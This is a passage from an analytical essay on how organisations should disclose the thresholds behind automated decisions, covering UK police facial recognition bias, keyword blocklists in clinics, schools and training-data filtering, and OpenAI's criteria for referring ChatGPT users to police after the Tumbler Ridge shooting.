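The government published the laboratory's findings in December 2025 with its own *Summary*. The *Summary* states that, at the setting police use, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This is true, but it omits which groups were affected, how large the difference was, what the circumstances were and what setting police use.

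The same document states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's table, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If so, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned the wrong face at least one time in ten, and possibly much more often, even with clear photographs. For Black women whose custody photographs are in the database, those circumstances are hardly limited. Outsiders cannot confirm this estimate while the threshold is secret.

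Officials had long known of the problem. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) dated the laboratory's first findings to March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September and raised the threshold. They reversed the change in October, the month ministers first heard of the problem. The final report reached the Home Office in April 2025 and the public that December.

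The Information Commissioner's Office said it was "disappointing" that it had not been told earlier and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a similar case from when the face search began. MacGregor, then the biometrics commissioner, had asked police to keep him informed, but he found out at a meeting that the search had gone live five days earlier.

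### The police case for the lower threshold

The chiefs reversed the change because forces complained that they were getting too few leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. According to the council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher setting significantly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

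There is a decent argument for that decision. Police treat a match as a lead and not as evidence, so an officer can discard a wrong candidate but can't recover the right one if the software never showed it. If the picture is of a rapist, losing the only lead is a far more serious mistake than spending a few minutes comparing faces. The laboratory's results give this argument some support. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A lower threshold also spreads the wrong candidates more evenly across the groups, although it increases their number in every group.

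The fall from 56% to 14% is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it counts searches that returned any possible match, right or wrong. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would lose only about 8% of the correct matches, but the police lost three-quarters of their leads. Perhaps most of those leads were wrong. Or perhaps blurred pictures from real cases score so far below the test's clear photographs that the higher threshold also discarded many correct matches. The laboratory warns that a threshold may need adjusting to the quality of the pictures. I suspect both explanations are true, but we would need more than my guess to decide how many people to expose to suspicion.

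The police could have settled the question by following up a sample of the lost leads and counting how many were right. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Human review as a safeguard

The government's main reassurance is that people check every match. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the operator's choice, and both are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. These checks presumably remove many wrong candidates, but nobody knows how many, because the laboratory tested only the software. The software picks the most similar faces from about 19 million photographs, so the wrong candidates look like the suspect and are harder for reviewers to rule out.

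By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The association of the elected commissioners who oversee the forces attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025).

The checks can fail. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury for a crime committed 100 miles away. Officers took him into custody even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. They had his photograph only because he had been wrongfully arrested in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police now have a second custody photograph of him, and he fears that it will lead to more false matches. We can't tell from one case how often reviewers fail, but this one shows how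 a false positive can make another more likely.

If a police force says that "a human checks every match," it should publish how accurate those checks are, just as it should for the software. It could mix searches with known answers into its operators' ordinary work and publish how many wrong candidates they accept, by group.

### The inspection and the new law

Ministers asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and its findings came out in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face recognition software, reports that inspectors found officers relying too heavily on possible matches in some cases. The inspectors confirmed that the software is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become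 a suspect with no record of why. These gaps make it very hard to establish whom the bias affected.

CaraComp also reports the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The national database handles about 25,000 searches a month, so most of these searches were probably run on it. If so, the police were almost certainly not using the strict threshold, under which only 14% of searches produced a match.

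The government had announced its plans for the law on 4 November, in response to a public consultation, not the inspection. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing bodies. William Webster, whose post as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner is one of these, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The Home Office's announcement does not promise to publish operating thresholds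 or changes to them.

It does describe the replacement software, made by the company Idemia, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The evidence is good, but it supports that claim only for certain settings, not for the software as a whole. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's test the new software found everyone it should have and returned no wrong faces, in any group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. The test gives no such assurance outside that range. The government's own *Summary* of the test stated only that there are settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups.

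Police forces will be able to adopt the new software from 2027. In the meantime, updating their existing software may have been another way to reduce the bias. Cognitec told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions of its product, up to 5.9, are more accurate and much less biased than the 5.5 that police use. If that is right, police were choosing between leads and fairness partly because their software was out of date.

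### What a notice of a changed threshold should contain

The police had most of what they needed to write an informative notice in October 2024. Because they have kept the real thresholds secret, this example pretends that they went from 0.90 to 0.80, and uses the laboratory's results for those settings:

> On 14 October we lowered the threshold for face searches from 0.90 to 0.80. The National Police Chiefs' Council made the decision after forces complained of too few leads. In tests with clear photographs, the new setting finds 99% of people who are in the database, up from 92%. When the person is not in the database, it returns somebody else's face in 2.7% of searches, up from none. The figure is 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The people wrongly returned are mostly from the same group as the person in the picture. We do not know how many of the extra leads in real cases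 will be correct. We will count them by group and publish the results in April, when we will review the setting. We have told the Information Commissioner's Office. If we have questioned you because of a face search, you can ask us which threshold we used.

Readers need the old threshold as much as the new one, along with the error rates at each, to see what the police gained and lost by the change. "Our threshold is 0.80" gives them nothing to compare it with. Both sets of error rates have to come from the same test, because otherwise the effect of using different images could be mistaken for an effect of the threshold.

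The notice also gives the actual reason for the decision. "To improve operational effectiveness" would be true too, but it would hide that the police measured effectiveness by the number of possible matches. Readers who know this can ask how many of those matches were correct.

Other British bodies already publish part of this. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official table, lists the threshold (0.64), the number of faces seen and the number of alerts raised for each use of live cameras at the port of Holyhead. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports the three thresholds at which testers compared groups and identifies the two at which they found no statistically significant differences. A small test can miss a real difference, so such reports should also include the rates themselves. Police may have reasons to treat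 searches of stored photographs differently, but they can't justify this merely by saying that a threshold is a technical setting.

An organisation's choice of software can also change who bears the errors, even if the threshold stays the same. New software may score the same faces differently, and the laboratory warns that thresholds for different products are not comparable. In the test, Cognitec's thresholds run from 0 to 1, while those tested for Idemia are in the thousands. The clinic would face the same problem if its vendor updated the model and left the threshold at 0.40. It should run a set of old messages through both versions, count the errors in each language, and issue a notice if the results differ.

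The government's *Summary* leaves the police to decide changes to the new police software's national settings "as a matter of operational policy". The police made the 2024 change the same way, and the public learned of it from journalists more than a year later.

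## Explaining keyword lists and blocklists

A keyword list has no threshold to calculate from, so even someone who has the whole list can't tell how many false alarms its developers would accept to avoid a miss.

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic, "my chest feels tight". The clinic's keyword list includes "chest pain" but not "chest feels tight", so only the score can flag the message.

### How a list finds a match

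The simplest rule matches listed words only as written, so people can easily evade it by accident. In *Insecure messaging*, a study of how clinicians answer patients' messages, one clinician describes patients who mention as an afterthought that they get "chest pains" on the stairs. A search for the exact whole words "chest pain" would miss the plural. *Stemming*, which reduces words to a common root before comparing them, would catch it.

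Neither method catches "my chest feels tight". To catch it, someone has to add the phrase or write a looser rule, such as "chest" within five words of "pain", "tight" or "pressure". The looser rule would also flag a patient who says a new bandage feels tight across the chest.

The loosest rules match letters inside longer words. Digiday reports that the magazine publisher Hearst found keyword lists had blocked advertising on all its articles about the Duchess of Sussex because "Sussex" contains "sex".

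Developers can use several matching rules at once. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026), which selects web pages for training language models, checks each page's address against three lists. A word from the first list is enough to reject the page if it stands alone between hyphens or full stops. A word from the second is enough even inside a longer word, and the third list requires two matches. Whoever assigns a word to a list therefore decides how much evidence is needed to reject a page.

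### Languages, and what a match triggers

The most obvious value judgment in a list is the choice of words, but the choice of languages and dialects is also a value judgment. If the clinic searches messages as patients wrote them, "me duele el pecho" will never match an English phrase. If it searches the machine translation, a match depends on whether the program translates the message as "I have chest pain" or "my chest hurts".

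Someone also decides what a match triggers, which can matter as much as the words. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous areas of biology from a language model's training data. Their list has 6,178 terms, and a document matches if it contains at least two. In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless. For the last phase of training, the researchers tried two responses to a match. Deleting every matching document removed 9.4% of the documents. Passing the matches to a classifier, a model trained to judge the text as a whole, and deleting only what the classifier also flagged removed 5.0%. (The classifier needed a threshold of its own. They set it at 0.0105, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.)

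When a classifier receives only the messages that match a keyword list, as at Cerebral, it can't flag anything the list missed. The clinic instead runs its list alongside the model, and either one can flag a message, so adding the list can increase both the emergencies caught and the false alarms, but can't reduce either. A disclosure should explain which arrangement applies, because "We use keywords and AI" describes both.

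### Counting a list's mistakes

To measure its list, the clinic needs a sample of messages that nurses have labelled:

1. Take a month's 10,000 messages and separate the 60 that match the list from the 9,940 that don't.
2. Keep all 60, and draw a random tenth of the rest, which is 994 messages.
3. Mix them together, so that the nurses can't tell which ones matched, and have the nurses label each as an emergency or not.
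4. Multiply the results for the 994 by ten.

Suppose the nurses find 20 emergencies among the 60 matches and 8 among the other 994, including "my chest feels tight". The clinic can then fill in this table:

| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the list | 20 | 40 |
| Doesn't match | about 80 | about 9,860 |

Two-thirds of the matches are false alarms, many from patients who wrote something like "no chest pain since Tuesday". On its own, the list misses about 80 emergencies in the month, though the 8 found in the sample are compatible with anything from about 35 to 160.

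The clinic also has the score, so the list should be judged by how much it adds to the score. Suppose 15 of the 20 emergencies and 5 of the 40 false alarms scored at least 0.40 anyway. The list then adds 5 emergencies and 35 false alarms, or 7 false alarms for each extra emergency. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would have added only 4 false alarms for each extra emergency, and the clinic chose not to do it. The clinic may have a good reason to treat the list differently, because chest pain can mean a heart attack, but it should be able to give that reason.

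The documents used to test a keyword list have to be a random sample. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list for removing writing about AI in conflict with people, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 such documents in a labelled set of 529, while removing less than 10% of the training data. This target makes it unusually clear that they minded missing a relevant document more than removing a harmless one. However, they drew many of the documents from web pages containing science-fiction terms, and a keyword list tends to look good when tested on documents found with keywords.

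### Whose writing the C4 list removed

The best-known audit of a blocklist concerns C4, a large collection of web text that Google researchers built to train language models. To keep out offensive language, they dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list came from a search engine, which had used it to keep those words out of the suggestions that appear as people type. Hiding a suggestion does little harm, but filtering C4 with the list also removed all the other text on those pages.

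In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

They then used a statistical model to estimate each page's English dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets and classifies text by vocabulary, so the listed words may have caused it to label some pages as African American English, which would exaggerate the gap. The list included a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

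The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive. Some were about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages were roughly what the list was meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build collections of web text.

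Developers have since added other filters, though *FLUX* shows that word lists were still in use in 2026. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran C4's list and six other filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of named people in the sentences each filter would remove. C4's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Three classifiers each removed less than 1% of either, but two of them were more uneven than the list, removing mentions of Western women at three to four times the rate for Western men. Part of the difference reflects what the filters target, since the Western women whose mentions they removed most often were pornographic actors.

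Replacing a list with a classifier therefore kept much more text but did not make the removals more even. Filtering has also become harder to check. C4's makers released versions with and without the filter, which let outsiders audit it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers now release neither their filtering code nor its results.

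### Software that flags pupils' words

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write or look up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against this monitoring, investigated one of the most common products. Maass, Barnett and Kelley report in *GoGuardian* that they requested records from 27 school districts in 2022 and 2023. Eight supplied data, and two more supplied part of what EFF requested.

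In one Texas district, the software flagged more than 900 web page visits in two months for the word "colon". The pages covered punctuation, anatomy and Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish surname is Colón. The software also searched the hidden code behind each page. It flagged the US Constitution on the National Archives website for "bloody" and "Nazi", which appeared only in the titles of linked books. These examples show how false alarms arise, but not how often, because EFF did not label a random sample.

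EFF asked the company why its list included "lesbian" and Spanish words such as "huevos", which means eggs but is also slang. The company replied that it had recently removed all LGBTQ terms and all terms in languages other than English. The software would no longer flag a Mexican menu for "huevos", but it would presumably also miss an explicit page written entirely in Spanish. The company had therefore also decided that the list would protect pupils from explicit material mainly in English. Even without the LGBTQ terms, the software still flagged an "am I gay" quiz for the words "sex" and "sexual".

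More recent evidence concerns Gaggle, which uses keywords and machine learning to flag material that, according to its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, a staff member then checks. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the company still sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 came from homework. One pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

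That leaves more than 400 alerts that officials took seriously, and they say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Nobody seems to have counted the pupils in danger whose writing never triggered an alert. People also disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, quote a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who welcomes alerts as a chance to meet pupils. They also describe a girl in Oklahoma who stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. About 10% of Vancouver's pupils were the subject of an alert in a year. No independent research shows that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence.

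### The case for lists

Advertisers use keyword lists to keep their advertisements off upsetting pages. Integral Ad Science (IAS), which rates pages for advertisers, took Reuters news pages that its own classifier had cleared and checked them against a typical keyword list. The list would have blocked 54% of the cleared pages overall and 4% of those in the lifestyle section, according to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*. It would have blocked an article about a film shoot that had "shot" in its address. But IAS sells the classifier as a replacement for keyword lists, and the test assumed the classifier was correct, so every disagreement counted as an error by the list.

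Classifiers often disagree with one another too. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues) compares ratings of 3,219 articles by three providers, including IAS. When two providers had rated the same article, they disagreed 23% of the time about whether it was safe for advertising. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since IAS uses 29 risk categories and another provider uses 10. Some of it is harder to explain. For example, IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs, and the researchers could find no reason when they read it. If a keyword list had blocked the article, someone could have looked up which word was responsible.

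Lists also take little work and computation. A small clinic can write a list of phrases in an afternoon. A simple text search let O'Brien and colleagues pass more than 90% of their documents without running the classifier on them. Engineers building a cybersecurity model started with about 800 keywords, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). The keywords found most of the relevant pages but also many irrelevant ones. A classifier did significantly better, but the engineers first had to assemble 26,000 labelled documents.

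The best argument for the clinic's list is that patients can rely on it. The clinic can promise that a message containing "chest pain" will go straight to a nurse, and a patient who knows this can use those words. The clinic can't promise this with a score. If a phrase causes trouble, anyone with access can also delete it without retraining a model.

People can inspect a list only if its owner lets them. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils and found little explanation of how the monitoring works. Public-records requests don't always help. In March 2026, a Texas court sided with a school district that had withheld records about its monitoring from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation. The following month, a federal judge found that the Lawrence school district had broken Kansas law by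 failing to answer pupils' requests about the software that replaced Gaggle (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*).

### Whether to publish the whole list

Publishing every word explains very little to most readers, though it seems the most honest course. One advertising blocklist contains 34,000 words, according to Press Gazette. Even a short list doesn't show whether the software matches parts of words or searches hidden code, or what happens after a match. Someone who read GoGuardian's list might have guessed that "colon" would cause trouble, but not that it would account for 900 flags in one district.

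Categories are easier to read but can mislead more, so they should be accompanied by error rates. GoGuardian's chief executive told two US senators that its software had generated 44 million alerts in 2020, about 90% of them for "explicit or inappropriate content". Maass and colleagues point out that the software had assigned that label, and that much of the content was neither explicit nor inappropriate.

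Example terms help if the owner doesn't pick the flattering ones. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of 100 of their terms, which included "bioinformatics" and "immunodeficient mice". A biologist can see that such a list will catch a lot of ordinary research. The terms that trigger the most matches are just as informative, because a handful of them may cause most of the false alarms.

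For patients, then, the clinic would do better with a short account than with the bare list:

> We translate Spanish messages by machine, and our assistant then searches every message for a list of English phrases, such as "chest pain". If it finds one, a nurse reads the message at once. In March the list caught 20 emergencies and raised 40 false alarms. We estimate that it missed about 80 emergencies. The assistant's score caught about 45 of those, and the other 35 waited in the ordinary queue. One of the missed messages included the words "my chest feels tight". If you have any trouble with your chest, please telephone instead of writing. Jo Marsh, our head nurse, decides what is on the list and reviews it every three months.

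An auditor still needs the full list and the matching rules, since a summary can leave out an embarrassing word. The clinic could also give them to any patient who asks, unless it has reason to fear that people would use them to evade the list. Naming Marsh gives patients someone to ask, and someone to tell when the list is missing words they used to describe an emergency.

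## Explaining escalation rules

When the clinic's assistant flags a message, a nurse reads it, as the patient intended. Other escalation rules pass people's words to someone they never meant to reach, such as a parent or the police. False alarms and misses both do more harm under these rules. A false alarm at the clinic takes up a minute or two of a nurse's time, but a chatbot user whom a company wrongly reports to the police may have officers come to their door. If the company fails to report a real threat, several people may die.

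### A chain of thresholds

Under rules of this kind, software usually flags a conversation, staff review it, and someone decides whether to refer it outside the company. Each step has its own threshold, although the later thresholds tend to be words like "credible" and "imminent" instead of scores.

Setting each threshold means weighing the violence that a warning might prevent against a different loss. If the software flags conversations readily, staff will read many private conversations from people who meant no harm. If reviewers are quick to see danger, people will lose their accounts over a short story or a bad mood. If the company is quick to refer cases, the police will question innocent people.

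Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 of them are planning violence. Monitoring software that flags 99% of people planning violence and 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 10 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

No police force could use that list, so the company's staff have to narrow it. Suppose reviewers pass on 9 of the 10 real cases and 1% of the false flags. Investigators then refer 6 of the 9 to the police, and 2% of the others:

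| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Software flags | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| Reviewers pass on | 9 | 1,000 |
| Investigators refer | 6 | 20 |

The police hear about 26 people, 6 of whom are dangerous. To identify them, staff read 100,000 strangers' conversations, which takes more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. The company could truthfully advertise software that catches 99% of people planning violence, but the whole process catches 60% of them, and staff decisions cause nearly all the misses. Better software would help mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Catching 100% instead of 99% would add 0.1 people to those caught, while halving the false flags would spare 50,000 people from having their conversations read.

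If the investigators lowered their threshold, they might refer 8 of the 9 real cases and 100 of the 1,000 others. The police would then hear about 2 more people who are planning violence and 80 more who are not. Many people would accept that tradeoff if an officer only visited briefly, but fewer would if the police broke down doors or held suspects for weeks. The company can't properly weigh missed cases against mistaken referrals without knowing what the police will do, which varies from country to country.

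In reality, nobody knows how many users are planning violence. Some people write about violence for months without deciding whether to commit it, so even a perfect reader couldn't sort every user into the table's two columns.

### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

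Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. On 26 February, two days after the meeting, the company's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to them that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", so the account did not meet the company's threshold for a referral. According to Giansante's opinion piece for the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some employees had disagreed at the time and urged the company to alert the police.

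The software had flagged the account, and reviewers had thought it serious enough for a ban, but the case did not meet the last threshold. A ban removes a person from the service but warns nobody outside it. Even the removal may fail, since OpenAI found after the shooting that the same person had a second account.

We can't easily judge whether the threshold was unreasonable at the time. We know that the owner of one banned account went on to kill, but we don't know how many other people OpenAI banned that year for similar conversations who hurt nobody. If there were ten, reporting them all seems plainly right, but if there were fifty thousand, the police would have had little chance of picking out the person who went on to kill.

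Before the shooting, OpenAI had published a short version of the rule in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). If reviewers found that a case involved an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The statement about self-harm is a good disclosure because it gives both the choice and the value behind it.

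The reaction at the time was mostly about privacy. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, reported that people were "incensed" to learn that the company scanned conversations and might call the police. Six months later, ministers were demanding to know why the company hadn't called the police.

### What "more flexible" leaves out

O'Leary's letter also said that "several months ago" OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. If the company discovered the June 2025 account today, the letter said, it would refer it.

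This is more informative than most announcements of a changed threshold. It gives the direction of the change, a reason for it, and an example of a case that would now be decided differently. But a looser standard will almost certainly lead the company to report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. "More flexible" makes the change sound like an improvement with no downside, and the letter contains no estimate of how many such reports to expect.

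OpenAI could take every account it banned for violence in the first half of 2025, apply both sets of criteria, and publish how many it would have referred under each. The letter already does this for one account, though by then everyone knew what its owner had done. Reviewers who didn't know might have been less sure, so a fair test would mix unlabeled conversations from the banned accounts into their ordinary work.

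The date of the change matters too. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about it. The change was made "several months" before 26 February, which suggests that OpenAI loosened the criteria before the shooting. If so, the account may already have met the new standard while there was still time to warn someone, and apparently nobody went back to check. Leaving old cases closed when the criteria change is a default, and a company should disclose it like any other default.

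### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI first described the whole chain in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post of 28 April. It uses several software tools, including classifiers and blocklists, to look for signs of trouble. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user, or send it for a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

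The chain can also end with someone other than the police. If a teenager has linked an account to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a person for the company to notify. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July the company has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes a teenager's account over violence. Warning a friend the user chose in advance involves much less suspicion than calling the police, so the company can reasonably set a lower threshold for it.

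The first figure came on 30 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not break the number down by country or type of threat, compare it with an earlier quarter, or report how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

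O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals a quarter is about one user in a million, or fewer. The company evidently isn't reporting everyone who writes something dark. But the figure would be the same whether 10 of the referrals were mistaken or 190.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent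 man in custody, but the case does not yet prove either.

What the public could learn before the shooting and what it can learn now compare as follows:

| | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for telling the police | "Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user names no target, means or time |
| What happens when a case meets it | OpenAI "may refer" it | OpenAI notifies the police |
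| Who decides | A small trained team | Trained reviewers, then investigators, with outside experts for hard cases |
| Number of referrals | Not given | Over 200 in one quarter |
| Number of cases reviewed | Not given | Not given |
| Referrals that proved unfounded | Not given | Not given |

Readers can't tell whether every change of wording reflects a change in practice. "Risk" seems broader than "threat", and the newer sentence omits "serious physical". Either the company now reports people over lesser harms, or it only shortened the sentence.

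OpenAI does not seem to have published any of the following:

- how many conversations its staff read, and how many users it bans or investigates for violence
- how many referrals the police found to be baseless, and how many it never heard about again
- how many people it reviewed but did not refer, and who later hurt someone
- the structured criteria, and the date on which it loosened its standard
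- whether it tells people that it has referred them, and how they can correct a mistake (users can appeal a ban, but the April post mentions no appeal against a referral)

Some of these are hard to count. Police forces may not report back, and if officers visit someone who then does nothing, nobody can be sure whether they prevented an attack or frightened a harmless person. The company could still publish what it knows, with a separate count of cases whose outcome it never learned. It already publishes exact counts in other categories. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments.

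The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with further reports every six months. Rijo notes that the company has committed to "relevant data" and "meaningful findings" but has not listed any metrics. The number of conversations reviewed and the number of unfounded referrals would be the most useful additions, because without them readers can't estimate the downsides of a lower threshold.

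### The case for a duty to report

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, responded to O'Leary's letter by arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. He wants one minimum threshold for every company in Canada. Federal ministers also pressed OpenAI to change its rules and warned that they might legislate.

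Giansante makes the fullest case for a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions that they link to money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. No comparable law covers AI companies, so they decide for themselves whether to report, and Giansante expects their incentives to favour doing nothing.

Families of the victims are trying to establish a duty to warn through the courts. British Columbia and a local school board joined them on 21 September 2026 by filing suit in a California court. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th suit over the shooting in that court. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the company's leaders declined. No court has tested that allegation. The legal argument starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976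 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to warn, which no court has applied to an AI company.

OpenAI asked the court in December to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, the company argues that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the chatbot behaved responsibly, but OpenAI does not say in either of its two posts about its process whether repeated refusals count towards a flag.

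The comparison with a psychotherapist is weak in one respect, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients well and can ask another question before deciding. A company that screens hundreds of millions of strangers has the problem shown in the invented example, where nearly every alarm is false. But by the time OpenAI decided not to refer this account, its staff had already read the conversations. Their position was then much closer to the therapist's, since they had one troubling case to decide.

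### The case for publishing the rule first

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist says he thinks ministers drew the wrong lesson. He sees the failure as one of disclosure, since so little was public that a minister had to call in executives to learn their safety policies. He would first make companies disclose their standards for escalating cases and their yearly totals of reports to the authorities. If the standards then look too strict, he thinks the government should develop uniform ones. He warns that lowering the standards straight away risks police investigations of innocent users and more corporate surveillance, and that the same logic could extend to email and text messages.

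The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy supports regulating chatbots but warns against simply requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could legislate but says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

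Geist's argument about surveillance applies more to some steps in escalation than to others. Lowering the threshold for referral doesn't by itself require anyone to read more conversations, since investigators would be referring more of the cases they already have, but it does put more innocent people under suspicion. A legal duty might have wider effects, because a company that could be sued for every case it missed would also have reason to flag and read more conversations.

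He also argues that OpenAI should be judged by its processes and by whether it followed them. That is fair, but outsiders can't yet make that judgment. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history. By late October, OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). A federal judge has since refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so part of the record may soon be public.

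The two sides disagree less about the June 2025 account than the argument suggests, since OpenAI now says it would report that account. They disagree more about the many less alarming accounts. Geist has the stronger argument on those for now, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people a lower threshold would expose or how many attacks it might stop. The weakness of his approach is that publication takes time, and someone may die in the meantime whom a stricter duty would have saved.

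### Canada's bill, and the other companies

Canada's government has so far chosen something close to Geist's order. It introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. Under the text that the Parliament of Canada published at first reading, chatbot companies would have to file a safety plan with a new regulator, but would not have to report anyone to the police. The plan would have to include the criteria, "if any", they use to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each.

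The public would see less than the regulator. Companies must remove from the published version the circumstances of each notification and anything that could prejudice a criminal investigation. They may also leave out confidential technical or commercial information, and a company could claim that its detailed criteria qualify. The bill doesn't require companies to report how many conversations staff reviewed or how many notifications were unfounded, though later regulations could add both requirements.

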